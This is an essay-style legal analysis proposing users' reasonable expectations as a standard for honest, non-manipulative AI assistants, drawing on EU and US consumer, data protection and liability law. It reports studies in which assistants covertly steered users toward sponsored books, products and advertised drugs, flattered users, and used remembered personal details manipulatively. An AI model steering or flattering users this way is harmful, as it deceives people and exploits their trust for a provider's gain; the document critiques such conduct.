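# Reasonable User Expectations as a Legal Standard for Honest and Non-Manipulative AI Assistants

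## The proposal and the laws it draws on

Courts and regulators use reasonable expectations as a standard when one party knows more or holds more power than the other. They look at what the weaker party could fairly count on and hold the stronger party to it. European consumer law, European data protection law and American consumer law all contain some version of this standard. It could also apply to AI assistants, which are conversational systems that use language models to answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. An assistant would then behave acceptably as long as it influenced its users only in ways they may reasonably expect.

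Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest a book. The assistant recommends a novel and warmly explains why it suits them. The company behind the assistant earns money if they pick that novel, but the user doesn't know this and takes the recommendation as neutral advice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested nearly this case with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant picked one title from a real Kindle catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time. Participants chose a sponsored title 22.4% of the time when the search page put those titles near the top, and 61.2% of the time when the researchers instructed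 the assistant to nudge people towards them.

Fewer than one in four people in that nudged group reported any bias. They also mostly stood by their choices. Participants could swap their book for a one-dollar bonus, and the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored. The assistant may have given people good reasons to want a book, and they went on wanting it, or it may have drawn on trust they would have withheld had they known whom it was working for. The numbers alone aren't enough to choose between these readings, because the disagreement is over what the assistant owed the user.

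The question matters commercially because advertising is moving into ChatGPT and Gemini, as The Conversation reported in *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models in a range of situations where the user's interest conflicted with the company's. In many of these situations, most of the models gave responses that favored the company. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

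### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

As a working definition, persuasion is influence that gives a person reasons or information and leaves the person to weigh them. Deception is causing or maintaining a false belief through a false statement, a true but misleading one, or an omission. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it.

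Deception and manipulation overlap. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, gives the example of a shopping site with a fake countdown timer, which makes the buyer falsely believe the offer is about to end and also rushes them into deciding without thinking. But one can occur without the other, and in one condition of the book experiment it is hard to say what remained once the deception was removed. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the assistant would promote some titles, and labelled each of those titles "Sponsored". Participants still chose a sponsored title 55.5% of the time, a drop from 61.2% that was not statistically significant. When asked afterwards which products the assistant had favoured, participants in this group did badly, and the researchers suspect that many never connected the label with the advice they were getting. If so, the false belief persisted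 despite the disclosure, and giving everyone the facts was not enough to make this honest persuasion.

### The laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with personal data. *The Perfect Match?* (Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna, 2017) distinguishes consumer law, which deals with fair contracting, from data protection law, which deals with fair processing. An important goal of data protection law, it argues, is to protect people against abuse of information asymmetry, so the law covers more than privacy. Article 5(1)(a) requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Of these duties, fairness matters most for assistants. It applies when a provider (the company that offers the assistant) processes information about an identifiable person, as it will in most chats. Independent data protection authorities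 in each member state enforce the regulation. A pending proposal called the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June, concerns this proposal.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 protects consumers against traders who mislead or pressure them. The European Commission's proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net". The directive covers conduct before, during and after a transaction, and it binds any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. National consumer authorities and courts enforce it. Of the laws in this group, it comes closest to the book case, because its tests for misleading practices are designed to catch practices like hiding a commercial motive.

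The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers against standard terms that they had no chance to negotiate and that tilt the contract heavily against them. National courts apply it, and a term they find unfair does not bind the consumer. It bears on assistants a little less directly, through providers' terms of use. The directive gives reason to doubt that a provider can settle what users are entitled to expect with a sentence deep in those terms saying that recommendations may reflect payments.

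In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar statutes. Dickinson compares the American and European tests, which are similar. American law bars material misrepresentations likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, while the UCPD bars practices likely to deceive an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Both also leave buyers with some duty to protect themselves, so a reasonableness standard for assistants limits what users can demand as well as what providers can do.

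AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Sayyed (2026) points to FTC actions against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and against IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all over the companies' claims about AI performance. In July 2026 the agency proposed to examine the products' outputs as well. It released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July, with comments due by the end of the month. The FTC's announcement (2026) referred to companies that may be manipulating their systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy".

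The FTC's draft policy statement is about as close as any regulator has come to judging an assistant by what its users may expect. The draft follows an executive order directed at state AI laws, and the FTC says it is worried about hidden ideological aims, but the legal theory looks broader. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, steering outputs away from users' reasonable expectations may be deception whatever the developer's motive, while mere errors are not. On that reading, deliberately tilting answers towards a sponsor's novel would qualify as easily as tilting them towards a political view.

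### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The UCPD may soon be replaced. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would repeal the entire directive. It would keep the directive's substance, namely the general ban on unfair practices, the provisions on misleading actions and omissions and on aggressive practices, and the annexed list of practices that are always unfair.

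The new act would be a regulation, which applies directly, rather than a directive, which each of the 27 member states has to pass into national law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the real reason for the switch is that the Commission wants to pursue EU-wide infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and can only enforce provisions that apply directly. The act would also add a chapter of nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. They cover influencer marketing, personalised advertising and pricing, in-game currencies and addictive design, and include a general prohibition on interfaces that deceive or manipulate. Breaching any of them would automatically make a practice unfair.

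Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the act's name a misnomer because it would also govern offline selling. They also note that the draft clarifies what counts as a "transactional decision", which the UCPD protects. The term covers choices such as whether to buy or pay for something, and the draft now spells out that it includes continuing to use a service. This matters a good deal for assistants, because someone who uses a free one may never buy anything through it but decides every day whether to keep using it.

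In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the package, including its attention to AI agents that act on people's behalf. She reports the Commission's estimate that the package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, but objects that it still leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves.

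The proposal is not law. As of 12 November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions, and both must agree on a text. The act would then apply twelve months after entering into force. This uncertainty has limited effect on how assistants can be judged, because the core tests come from the UCPD and would stand whether the proposal passes as drafted or fails.

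### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", names a quality and leaves someone to judge each case afterwards. The draft act contains both. Influencers would have to mark each paid communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", which is a rule because anyone can check whether they did. The general clause against unfair practices is a standard, as is any test based on reasonable expectations.

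Rules are easy to follow and check, but new technology tends to fall outside their wording. The UCPD's list, for example, already forbids traders to show search results without disclosing paid placement. Lawyers could argue over whether an assistant's reply is a search result, but the user has the same mistaken belief either way. A standard covers the reply whether or not it counts as a search result.

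A broad standard creates uncertainty, which Dickinson considers a serious drawback. He criticizes the EU's Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from using designs that manipulate users or impair their choices. In his view, this wording covers truthful offers that are merely very persuasive, and it makes companies less willing to experiment. A provider could fairly ask how persuasive its assistant may be before it breaks the law. European consumer law addresses this problem by combining a list of banned practices with a general clause that covers whatever the list misses. Something similar might work for assistants, though a model would then need to exercise judgement as well as follow a list.

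### Enforcing the law and borrowing from it

An authority can enforce these laws against a provider. The people who design an assistant can also borrow a test from the law and train the model to meet it, whether or not any statute applies to the conversation. These two separate uses are easy to confuse, and an argument that supports enforcing a law may not support borrowing its test.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call this borrowing from law "legal alignment" and distinguish it from regulating AI companies. A legally aligned system would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, even if fraud law did not apply to it. Their main argument is about legitimacy. Companies now mostly train assistants to follow specifications the companies wrote or to satisfy individual users' preferences, while legal rules ideally come from a public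 and accountable process. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard for good behaviour and say it does not replace regulation.

Designers can apply a test borrowed from a statute to cases the statute does not cover. The UCPD applies only to traders' practices toward consumers that are connected with selling or supplying a product. An assistant that slants its account of an election may fall outside the directive, but its designers can still ask whether users would have expected the slant. Kolt and colleagues warn that legal concepts made for humans, especially intent, may not fit AI systems. A test of expectations mostly avoids this difficulty because it is based on the user's position and requires no theory of the model's intent.

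The test also loses its independent check when a provider borrows it. When the FTC brings a case, the company can contest it and a judge can decide. A provider applying the test to itself decides what its users may reasonably expect, and it has an interest in concluding that they may expect little.

### Four criteria

People have to be able to judge cases by a norm for assistants, whether anyone enforces it or borrows it. If an assistant pushes a sponsored novel without disclosing the payment, two competent people should reach the same judgment. That case is easy, and a better test is one where the assistant pushes the novel just as hard but a label warns users about the sponsorship.

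It also has to be testable by someone outside the company. Salvi and colleagues could measure steering because they had assigned sponsorship at random, so they knew how often people would choose the sponsored titles without steering. Often there is no such baseline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the FTC's draft on the grounds that every model reflects subjective choices at every stage of its making, so there is no "unaltered" version from which an output could depart (EFF, 2026). This objection is strong against charges of political slant but much weaker against paid placement, where a tester can switch the payment on and off and compare the answers.

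Providers could also game the standard. As Steptoe reads the FTC's draft, a company can change what consumers may reasonably expect by disclosing, clearly and conspicuously, that its system puts other objectives ahead of the user's request. If a notice is enough, a provider can comply without changing the assistant, and the labelled condition of the book experiment suggests that the notice might change little for users. A norm based only on people's predictions would similarly loosen as they got used to paid answers.

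Finally, the norm has to cover harms more serious than a badly chosen novel. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports that across 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by physicians, a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. A patient who received such an answer could reasonably say they had expected something else. The norm is harder to apply to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Some users know that their assistant flatters them and return for that reason, so the flattery doesn't violate their expectations.

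## What the law means by reasonable expectations

Several laws that could apply to an AI assistant refer to what people may expect, but they use those expectations differently. In European data protection law, reasonable expectations are one factor weighed against others. In California, they limit the purposes for which a business may use personal data. European contract law uses them to define what a seller of digital services must deliver. Product liability law uses a similar standard, the safety people are entitled to expect, to determine when a manufacturer must pay for an injury.

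### Where the phrase appears

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis before it processes personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which lets a company process data without asking for consent. The company must have a lawful, specific and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not override it. Lawyers call this last condition the balancing test, and people's expectations are part of it. Under Recital 47, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, it is relevant whether people could reasonably expect the processing at the time and in the context in which the company collected their data.

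Companies tend to fail at the balancing test. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* reports that most organisations did so in a set of cases compiled for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the test to AI models. An authority may consider whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the kind of service, the source of the data and its privacy settings, the model's possible further uses, and whether people know their data is online. For a model that adapts to its users, it may also be relevant whether users knew they were providing personal details so the model could tailor its answers, and whether those details change the service only for them or for everyone. Meeting every transparency duty in the GDPR does not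 by itself mean that people can reasonably expect what a company does with their data.

Expectations don't decide the balance alone, though. AIG's *Response to EDPB consultation on processing based on Art 6(1)(f) GDPR* objects that they are just one aspect and do not automatically override a company's interests.

California gives them more force. Regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CPPA (2026), in the version in force since 1 January 2026, require the purposes for which a business collects or processes personal information to be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations. Five factors determine what those are, and the agency gives examples of each:

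- the relationship between consumer and business (people who use a flashlight app don't expect it to collect their location);
- the type, nature and amount of information (someone who registers a fingerprint to unlock a phone expects the company to use it only for that);
- the source of the information and the method of collecting it (people who hand over data for one product may not expect the company to use it for another);
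- how specific, explicit, prominent and clear the company's disclosures are, including its marketing;
- how apparent the involvement of other companies is (a shopper expects the courier to receive the delivery address).

A business may also use data for another purpose it has disclosed, if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Repairing faults in a service the consumer asked for is strongly linked to providing that service, while using data from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition is only weakly linked to providing storage. For anything else the business needs consent, which it can't get by pointing to general terms of use or by bundling the unexpected use with the expected one.

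The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers contracts for apps, cloud services and other digital products, including many where consumers provide personal data instead of paying money. Under the objective requirements in Article 8, a service must have the qualities and performance features that are normal for its type and that the consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements, particularly advertising, help determine what the consumer may expect. A provider that promotes its assistant as impartial therefore raises the standard it must meet, unless it can show, for example, that the claim could not have influenced anyone's decision to sign up. A provider that wants to deliver less must tell the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately.

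A court would still have to decide whether freedom from hidden commissions is a "quality" of an assistant in the way that security is a quality of a banking app. A broad reading has some support. Helberger and colleagues observed in 2017 that fair processing of personal data was increasingly part of what consumers reasonably expect from products. The directive's preamble gives the example of a shopping app that exposes credit card details because the trader neglected the GDPR's security duties. That trader may also have broken the contract with the consumer.

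The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect.

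The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of non-professional data, so a reader has no claim under it if an assistant steers them to a sponsored novel.

### One remembered detail, four questions

Anyone applying the standard has to decide whose expectation counts, what it is about, when it counts and how to prove it. The answers matter a great deal for an assistant with a memory, for example.

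In March, a user asks an assistant to improve a CV and mentions having lost a job and having enough savings for about three months. The assistant stores this. In June, the same user asks which laptop to buy, and the assistant could use the stored information in two ways. It could make a budget recommendation, suggesting a cheap refurbished machine and explaining that it took the user's finances into account. Or it could make an instalment recommendation, suggesting an expensive model on an instalment plan because people who are short of cash tend to accept such plans and the provider earns a commission.

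**Whose expectation?** The user might be an engineer who knows exactly how the memory works, or someone who believes every chat starts from nothing. The laws mostly set such differences aside. In the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023), which explains the Californian rule, the agency says it does not matter whether a particular consumer actually expected the processing. What counts is whether a reasonable consumer whose information the business is processing would expect it. (EU consumer law has a similar figure, the average consumer.)

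The answer still depends on whose expectations count. Reasonable users of this assistant have probably seen its memory advertised, while reasonable people in general may not know the feature exists. People who have just lost a job may also read an offer of easy credit differently from people with a salary. Some of the details the assistant remembers are about people who never used it. If the user had mentioned a partner's debts, the partner would have no relationship with the provider and would have seen none of its notices. The EDPB treats a direct link between person and company as relevant, which suggests that the partner has less reason than the user to expect the processing.

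The expectations in data protection law are about how a company uses data, those in contract law are about the features of a service, and those in product liability are about safety. None of these is quite an expectation that advice will be honest, so much depends on how one describes the conduct. The user gave the information to get help with a CV. If the service is CV help, laptop advice looks like a different service, and the Californian factors count against both recommendations. If the service is a general assistant that remembers its users, the budget recommendation is roughly what the user signed up for.

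A user who mentions dwindling savings plausibly expects the assistant to use that fact to help them. It is much less plausible that they expect the assistant to use it to help someone else make a sale. A provider would probably describe both uses as "personalised recommendations", which users do expect in general. The description therefore has to include the purpose of the personalisation to distinguish the two uses.

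A similar problem arises if the provider trains its model on the CV conversation, because the detail then affects the service everyone gets. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's data collection, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, partly because users could not reasonably expect processing of that kind and scale.

An assistant may also have to use its memory to meet users' expectations. Someone who told it about a nut allergy and later received a recipe containing almonds would complain that it forgot. The expectation here is about safety, and a provider that advertises a reliable memory will find it hard to argue that the user should have mentioned the allergy again.

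Recital 47 refers to what users can reasonably expect at the time of collection, which in this example is March. California also uses expectations at the time of collection to judge whether another purpose is compatible. If the provider launched the memory feature in May, users could have expected in March that the assistant would forget the conversation when it ended. An announcement in May may change what they can expect for later conversations, but not what they expected when they typed the sentence about their savings.

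Under contract law, a service supplied continuously has to conform to the contract throughout the supply period, so the assistant's later behaviour counts as well as its behaviour at the start. For product liability, the relevant moment is when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates still has control. A provider that hosts and updates its own assistant may therefore never reach a date after which its responsibility is fixed.

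The burden of proof varies by law. A company relying on legitimate interests must be able to show that it struck the balance properly. Under the Digital Content Directive, if a fault appears in a continuously supplied service during the contract, the trader must generally prove that the service conformed. In product liability, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, a court must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. It must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.

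It is less clear what would count as proof of an expectation. The EDPB and the CPPA list factors that an official could apply without consulting any users. For the laptop case, useful evidence might include the screen that introduced the memory feature, the provider's advertising, surveys of users, and a comparison of the assistant's recommendations with the commission switched on and off. The comparison would show what the assistant did and the surveys what people thought it would do, but neither would establish what people were entitled to expect.

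### Predictions and entitlements

The verb "expect" has two meanings. A manager may expect an employee to arrive late, because he always does, and still expect him to arrive on time. The first is a predictive expectation, a belief about what will happen. The second is a normative expectation, a claim about what someone is entitled to count on. A person can have either one without the other. A buyer may predict that a car dealer will conceal a fault and still have a right to hear about it. A user may predict that an assistant will keep every confidence as a priest would, even though nothing in the service justifies that belief.

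Legal texts switch between the two meanings, often without marking the change. The Californian examples are mostly predictive, describing what a consumer "likely expects" from an app or a pop-up notice. The CPPA also cites surveys and experiments to show that its factors match consumers' understanding. But its main justification for the rule is that consumers should have control over their information and be on a more equal footing with businesses, which is a claim about what consumers are owed.

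The EDPB's opinion also mixes the normative and the factual. What a person "can reasonably expect" sounds normative, but one of the factors, whether people are actually aware that their data is online, is factual. The Digital Content Directive combines both ideas in a single clause. Features must be "normal" for services of that type, which one could check by examining the market, and must also be what the consumer may reasonably expect. The product liability test is the most clearly normative, since it concerns the safety that people are *entitled* to expect.

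Mixing predictive and normative expectations does no harm in the case of a flashlight app that collects location data, because hardly anyone predicts the collection or would think it justified. The same may still be true of undisclosed steering by an assistant, since most of the nudged readers in the book experiment reported no bias. But if sponsored advice becomes familiar, most users may come to predict the instalment recommendation. A predictive test would then permit it, while a normative test might not.

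### The circularity objection

American constitutional lawyers have argued about this problem for decades. Since *Katz v United States* (1967), the Fourth Amendment's limits on police searches have depended largely on whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Taken literally, this test would let the government remove the protection by announcing that it was gone. In *Smith v Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court considered what would happen if the government declared on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court said that a normative inquiry would be proper in such a case.

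Providers of AI assistants have more ways to shape expectations than a television announcement. They write the notices, design the product and decide how it behaves every day. The objection to using reasonable expectations as a standard for them runs as follows:

1. A practice is fair if the people it affects may reasonably expect it.
2. What people may reasonably expect is whatever they have good grounds to predict.
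3. People have good grounds to predict what providers commonly do, or have announced that they will do.
4. Providers decide what they commonly do and announce.
5. So providers can make a practice fair by adopting it widely or announcing it.

This conclusion would defeat the purpose of the standard. It would be unfair for one provider to secretly slant its advice, but the practice would stop being unfair once the whole industry had done it for long enough. This could happen without a conspiracy, because each company could copy a slightly worse practice from its competitors and truthfully point out that users were used to it.

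The argument is valid, so keeping the standard means rejecting a premise. The obvious candidate is the claim that good grounds for a prediction make an expectation reasonable, which European law already rejects in several places. The EDPB, as noted, does not accept that companies make processing reasonably expected just by meeting their disclosure duties. vzbv's *"Legitimate Interest" as legal Basis for processing personal data* (2024), a submission from the federation of German consumer organisations, endorses the Board's position that people need not expect a kind of processing merely because companies in a sector commonly do it. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. By 2023 a great many users must have known that this was how Facebook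 made money, so the Court's statement makes more sense as a claim about what users were owed than as a prediction.

Häuselmann and Custers (2024) support this approach in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, arguing that processing can comply with every procedural rule and still be unfair. The Digital Content Directive is more vulnerable to changes in industry practice because it refers to features that are "normal" for a type of service. Once every assistant takes commissions, providers could argue that an assistant free of them is no longer normal.

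A normative reading prevents this decline, but if "reasonable" means "what people are entitled to", someone has to say where the entitlement comes from. It can't come from a finding that the practice is fair, because the test is supposed to establish that. Without an independent source, judges and regulators would be applying their own views of good conduct and calling them users' expectations.

### Contextual integrity

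The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers such a source. She argues that information carries the norms of the social setting in which people share it. She describes a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will use the information for treatment. If the doctor sells it to an employer, both the recipient and the terms change, and the sale breaks the norms of medicine even if the patient half suspected it would happen.

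These norms are older than any provider and don't depend on its privacy policy. Survey evidence suggests that ordinary people judge in roughly this way. In *Privacy Interests in Public Records*, Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum (2017) surveyed attitudes to information that the law treats as public, and found that people's judgements still varied with who was getting the information and on what terms. The CPPA cites this work in support of its five factors, which resemble Nissenbaum's list: relationship, type of information, source and the role of other parties.

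The theory separates the recommendations in the laptop case fairly well. The user told an adviser about their savings to get help. The budget recommendation uses the information for that purpose, but the instalment recommendation uses it for a sales pitch, even if the provider never passes it to anyone else.

However, applying the theory requires identifying the setting. A doctor's surgery has centuries of practice behind it, but a general assistant may act as a careers adviser, a shop and something like a friend in one afternoon. If the user thinks of the assistant as an adviser and the provider thinks of it as a shop, each can appeal to established norms. One could reply that the norms should follow the role the assistant takes on in the conversation. An assistant that says "given your situation, I'd go for this one" is talking like an adviser, so its provider can hardly claim afterwards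 the latitude allowed to a salesperson.

Established norms can also be bad, and Nissenbaum recognises that a theory based on them could protect whatever has become normal. She therefore treats a break with existing norms as a warning sign, and compares the old and new practices by the interests they serve, broader moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. An unfamiliar use of data may be acceptable if it serves those purposes better. This answers the circularity objection, but the outcome now depends largely on a judgement about the purpose of advice. Expectations are evidence for that judgement but don't settle it. The theory also concerns flows of information, so it is less useful when an assistant flatters a user without drawing on personal details.

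### Do expectations follow practice?

The objection also assumes that people adjust their expectations to what powerful institutions do and announce. Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested a version of this claim in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). They surveyed Americans just before and just after *Riley v California* (2014), and again one and two years later. The ruling, which was unanimous and widely reported, held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Expectations of privacy rose slightly right after the ruling, but only among the minority who had heard of it. They were back to their original level a year later and remained there after two years.

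In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (2016), participants read either vague or explicit privacy policy language about practices such as the automated scanning of emails. The wording made little difference to whether they thought the policy allowed the practice. The CPPA cites this study too, although the result is in some tension with the agency's fourth factor, which gives weight to how specific and explicit a disclosure is.

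These results weaken the objection where it concerns formal announcements, since a new court ruling or a rewritten clause may leave most people's expectations unchanged. They are weaker evidence about habit. Few of the people surveyed about *Riley* would ever have had police search their phones, whereas someone who talks to an assistant every day learns what to expect from its behaviour, even if they never read about it. Five years of sponsored answers could therefore change people's expectations even if a court ruling would not. The *Riley* surveys also tested a change that gave people more protection, and followed its effect for only two years.

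Judging users' expectations as of the time they share information gives some protection against this. If a user's expectations in March govern the information shared in March, a provider can't lower the standard for that information by changing its practices later. But the protection covers only information already shared, and each new group of users arrives with expectations formed in a worse market.

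### Using predictions in one direction

A legal test can consider what users actually expect without excusing every practice they have grown used to. Under the EDPB's opinion, failing to tell people about a practice can contribute to their not expecting it, but telling them does not establish that they can reasonably expect it. The same approach could apply to users' predictions in general. Users' surprise at what an assistant does would count against the provider, but even if they were not surprised, the provider would still have to show that the practice suits the role the assistant has taken on.

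On this approach, the instalment recommendation would fail today because few users would expect it. It could still fail in ten years, even if everyone expected it by then, because the user had shared the information with an adviser to get advice. Surveys would remain useful, but a company couldn't win a case by producing one that showed its customers had become cynical.

The approach would be too strict if every surprise were decisive. Some users will be surprised that an assistant remembers anything, however clearly the provider explained it, and some will expect it never to be wrong. The standard has to exclude such expectations as unreasonable. A provider has less room to call an expectation unreasonable if it created that expectation. If it advertises an assistant that "knows you and is on your side", Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive allows a consumer to hold it to that promise,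 and the user with three months of savings could fairly question whether the instalment plan was in their interest.

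## What users actually expect from AI assistants

If users' surprise counts against a provider, someone has to find out what surprises them. Surveys and behavioural experiments often give conflicting results. Surveys record beliefs that people can put into words and what they say they do. Experiments measure reliance, which people may not be aware of, by giving them an assistant and recording whether they follow its advice, check it or notice that it is steering them.

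Lawmakers draw on both. The Digital Fairness Act proposal builds on the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, an evaluation of EU consumer law that the European Commission finished in 2024. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* page, the evaluation used a public consultation, an external study and existing work such as a behavioural study of unfair practices online. It concluded that the existing directives were still necessary, but that the EU had to do more about problems such as dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. Consumers' reports of such practices are subjective, though. People may complain that a chatbot manipulated them when it only gave a bad answer, and may see nothing to complain about when it successfully steered them.

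### Do people take answers as accurate?

Many users know that assistants get things wrong. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from August 2026. Of those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Yet the share of adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year.

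People also say they check what AI assistants tell them. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that 68.0% of users said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Many described checking as a habit and said it didn't mean they distrusted the assistant. Respondents quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) were more selective, and mentioned checking when a task was consequential or when "something seems off".

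Users' behaviour suggests that they check answers less than this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of how often people inspected the sources an assistant cited. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Participants were satisfied even with answers from systems whose references were less accurate. People can also check an answer without opening a cited link, so these figures probably understate how much they verify.

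Surveys can also give very different results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted outputs without checking them, and over half reported mistakes at work because they had relied on AI too much. It also cites an index by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. The share in Germany was slightly lower, at 27%. The gap between the 66% who don't check and the 8.5% who rarely do is so large that it more likely comes from who answered and how the researchers worded the question than from how users behave. This makes it hard for a company or regulator to prove an expectation with a single survey.

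It is sensible to leave an answer unchecked if the answers are usually right, so researchers can test reliance more directly by planting errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with an assistant that researchers had loaded with plausible falsehoods. The participants who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

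Expertise does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for one of the two groups, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

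People who know less about AI seem to trust it more. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on health information with 500 US adults. Among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those who did worse on a short test of AI knowledge reported more trust in assistants and more confidence that they could tell when to rely on them. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among Americans without regular access to medical care. The people with the fewest ways to catch an error may therefore expect the most from AI assistants, and a legal test built around a well-informed average consumer would tend to overlook them.

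### Conversations and memory

The evidence on stored conversations is more limited, and it covers what users want from an assistant's memory more than whether they think the provider keeps their chats, trains on them or lets staff read them.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, 68 participants commented on whether assistants should learn from corrections. They wanted an assistant to remember their preferences and stop repeating mistakes they had pointed out. Some worried about privacy, or about the system learning false information from users.

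Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, looked at how people react when an assistant uses what it remembers. They interviewed 34 regular users aged 18 to 29 about eleven scenarios. Each scenario paired a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same message, and the interviewers did not at first tell participants about this difference. In one scenario, the assistant used details from earlier in the conversation to draw personal conclusions about the user. Several participants felt that it "crossed the line", and one complained of its "knowing too much detail". Of the 29 who recognised the reply as manipulative, eight still preferred it to the neutral one.

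These reactions fit the case of the user who mentioned dwindling savings in March and asked about laptops in June. People like an assistant that remembers things for their benefit, and some dislike finding out how much it has inferred. But neither study examined whether users expect a detail they gave for one purpose to affect a recommendation about something else months later. A provider could ask its users about that exact case, and their answers would be more useful in a dispute than answers to a general question about comfort with personalisation.

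### Whose side is the assistant on?

Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether assistants are honest and care about the user's well-being and "not just their own interests". Participants rated assistants higher on general qualities like these than on questions about acting on their advice or sharing information with them, so users may think an assistant means well and still hesitate to depend on it.

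A few of the young people whom Shi and colleagues interviewed assumed AI assistants were neutral. One, who rated her own knowledge of AI as low, described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left no room for manipulation. Another interviewee expected promotions in an assistant's answers, saying that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model".

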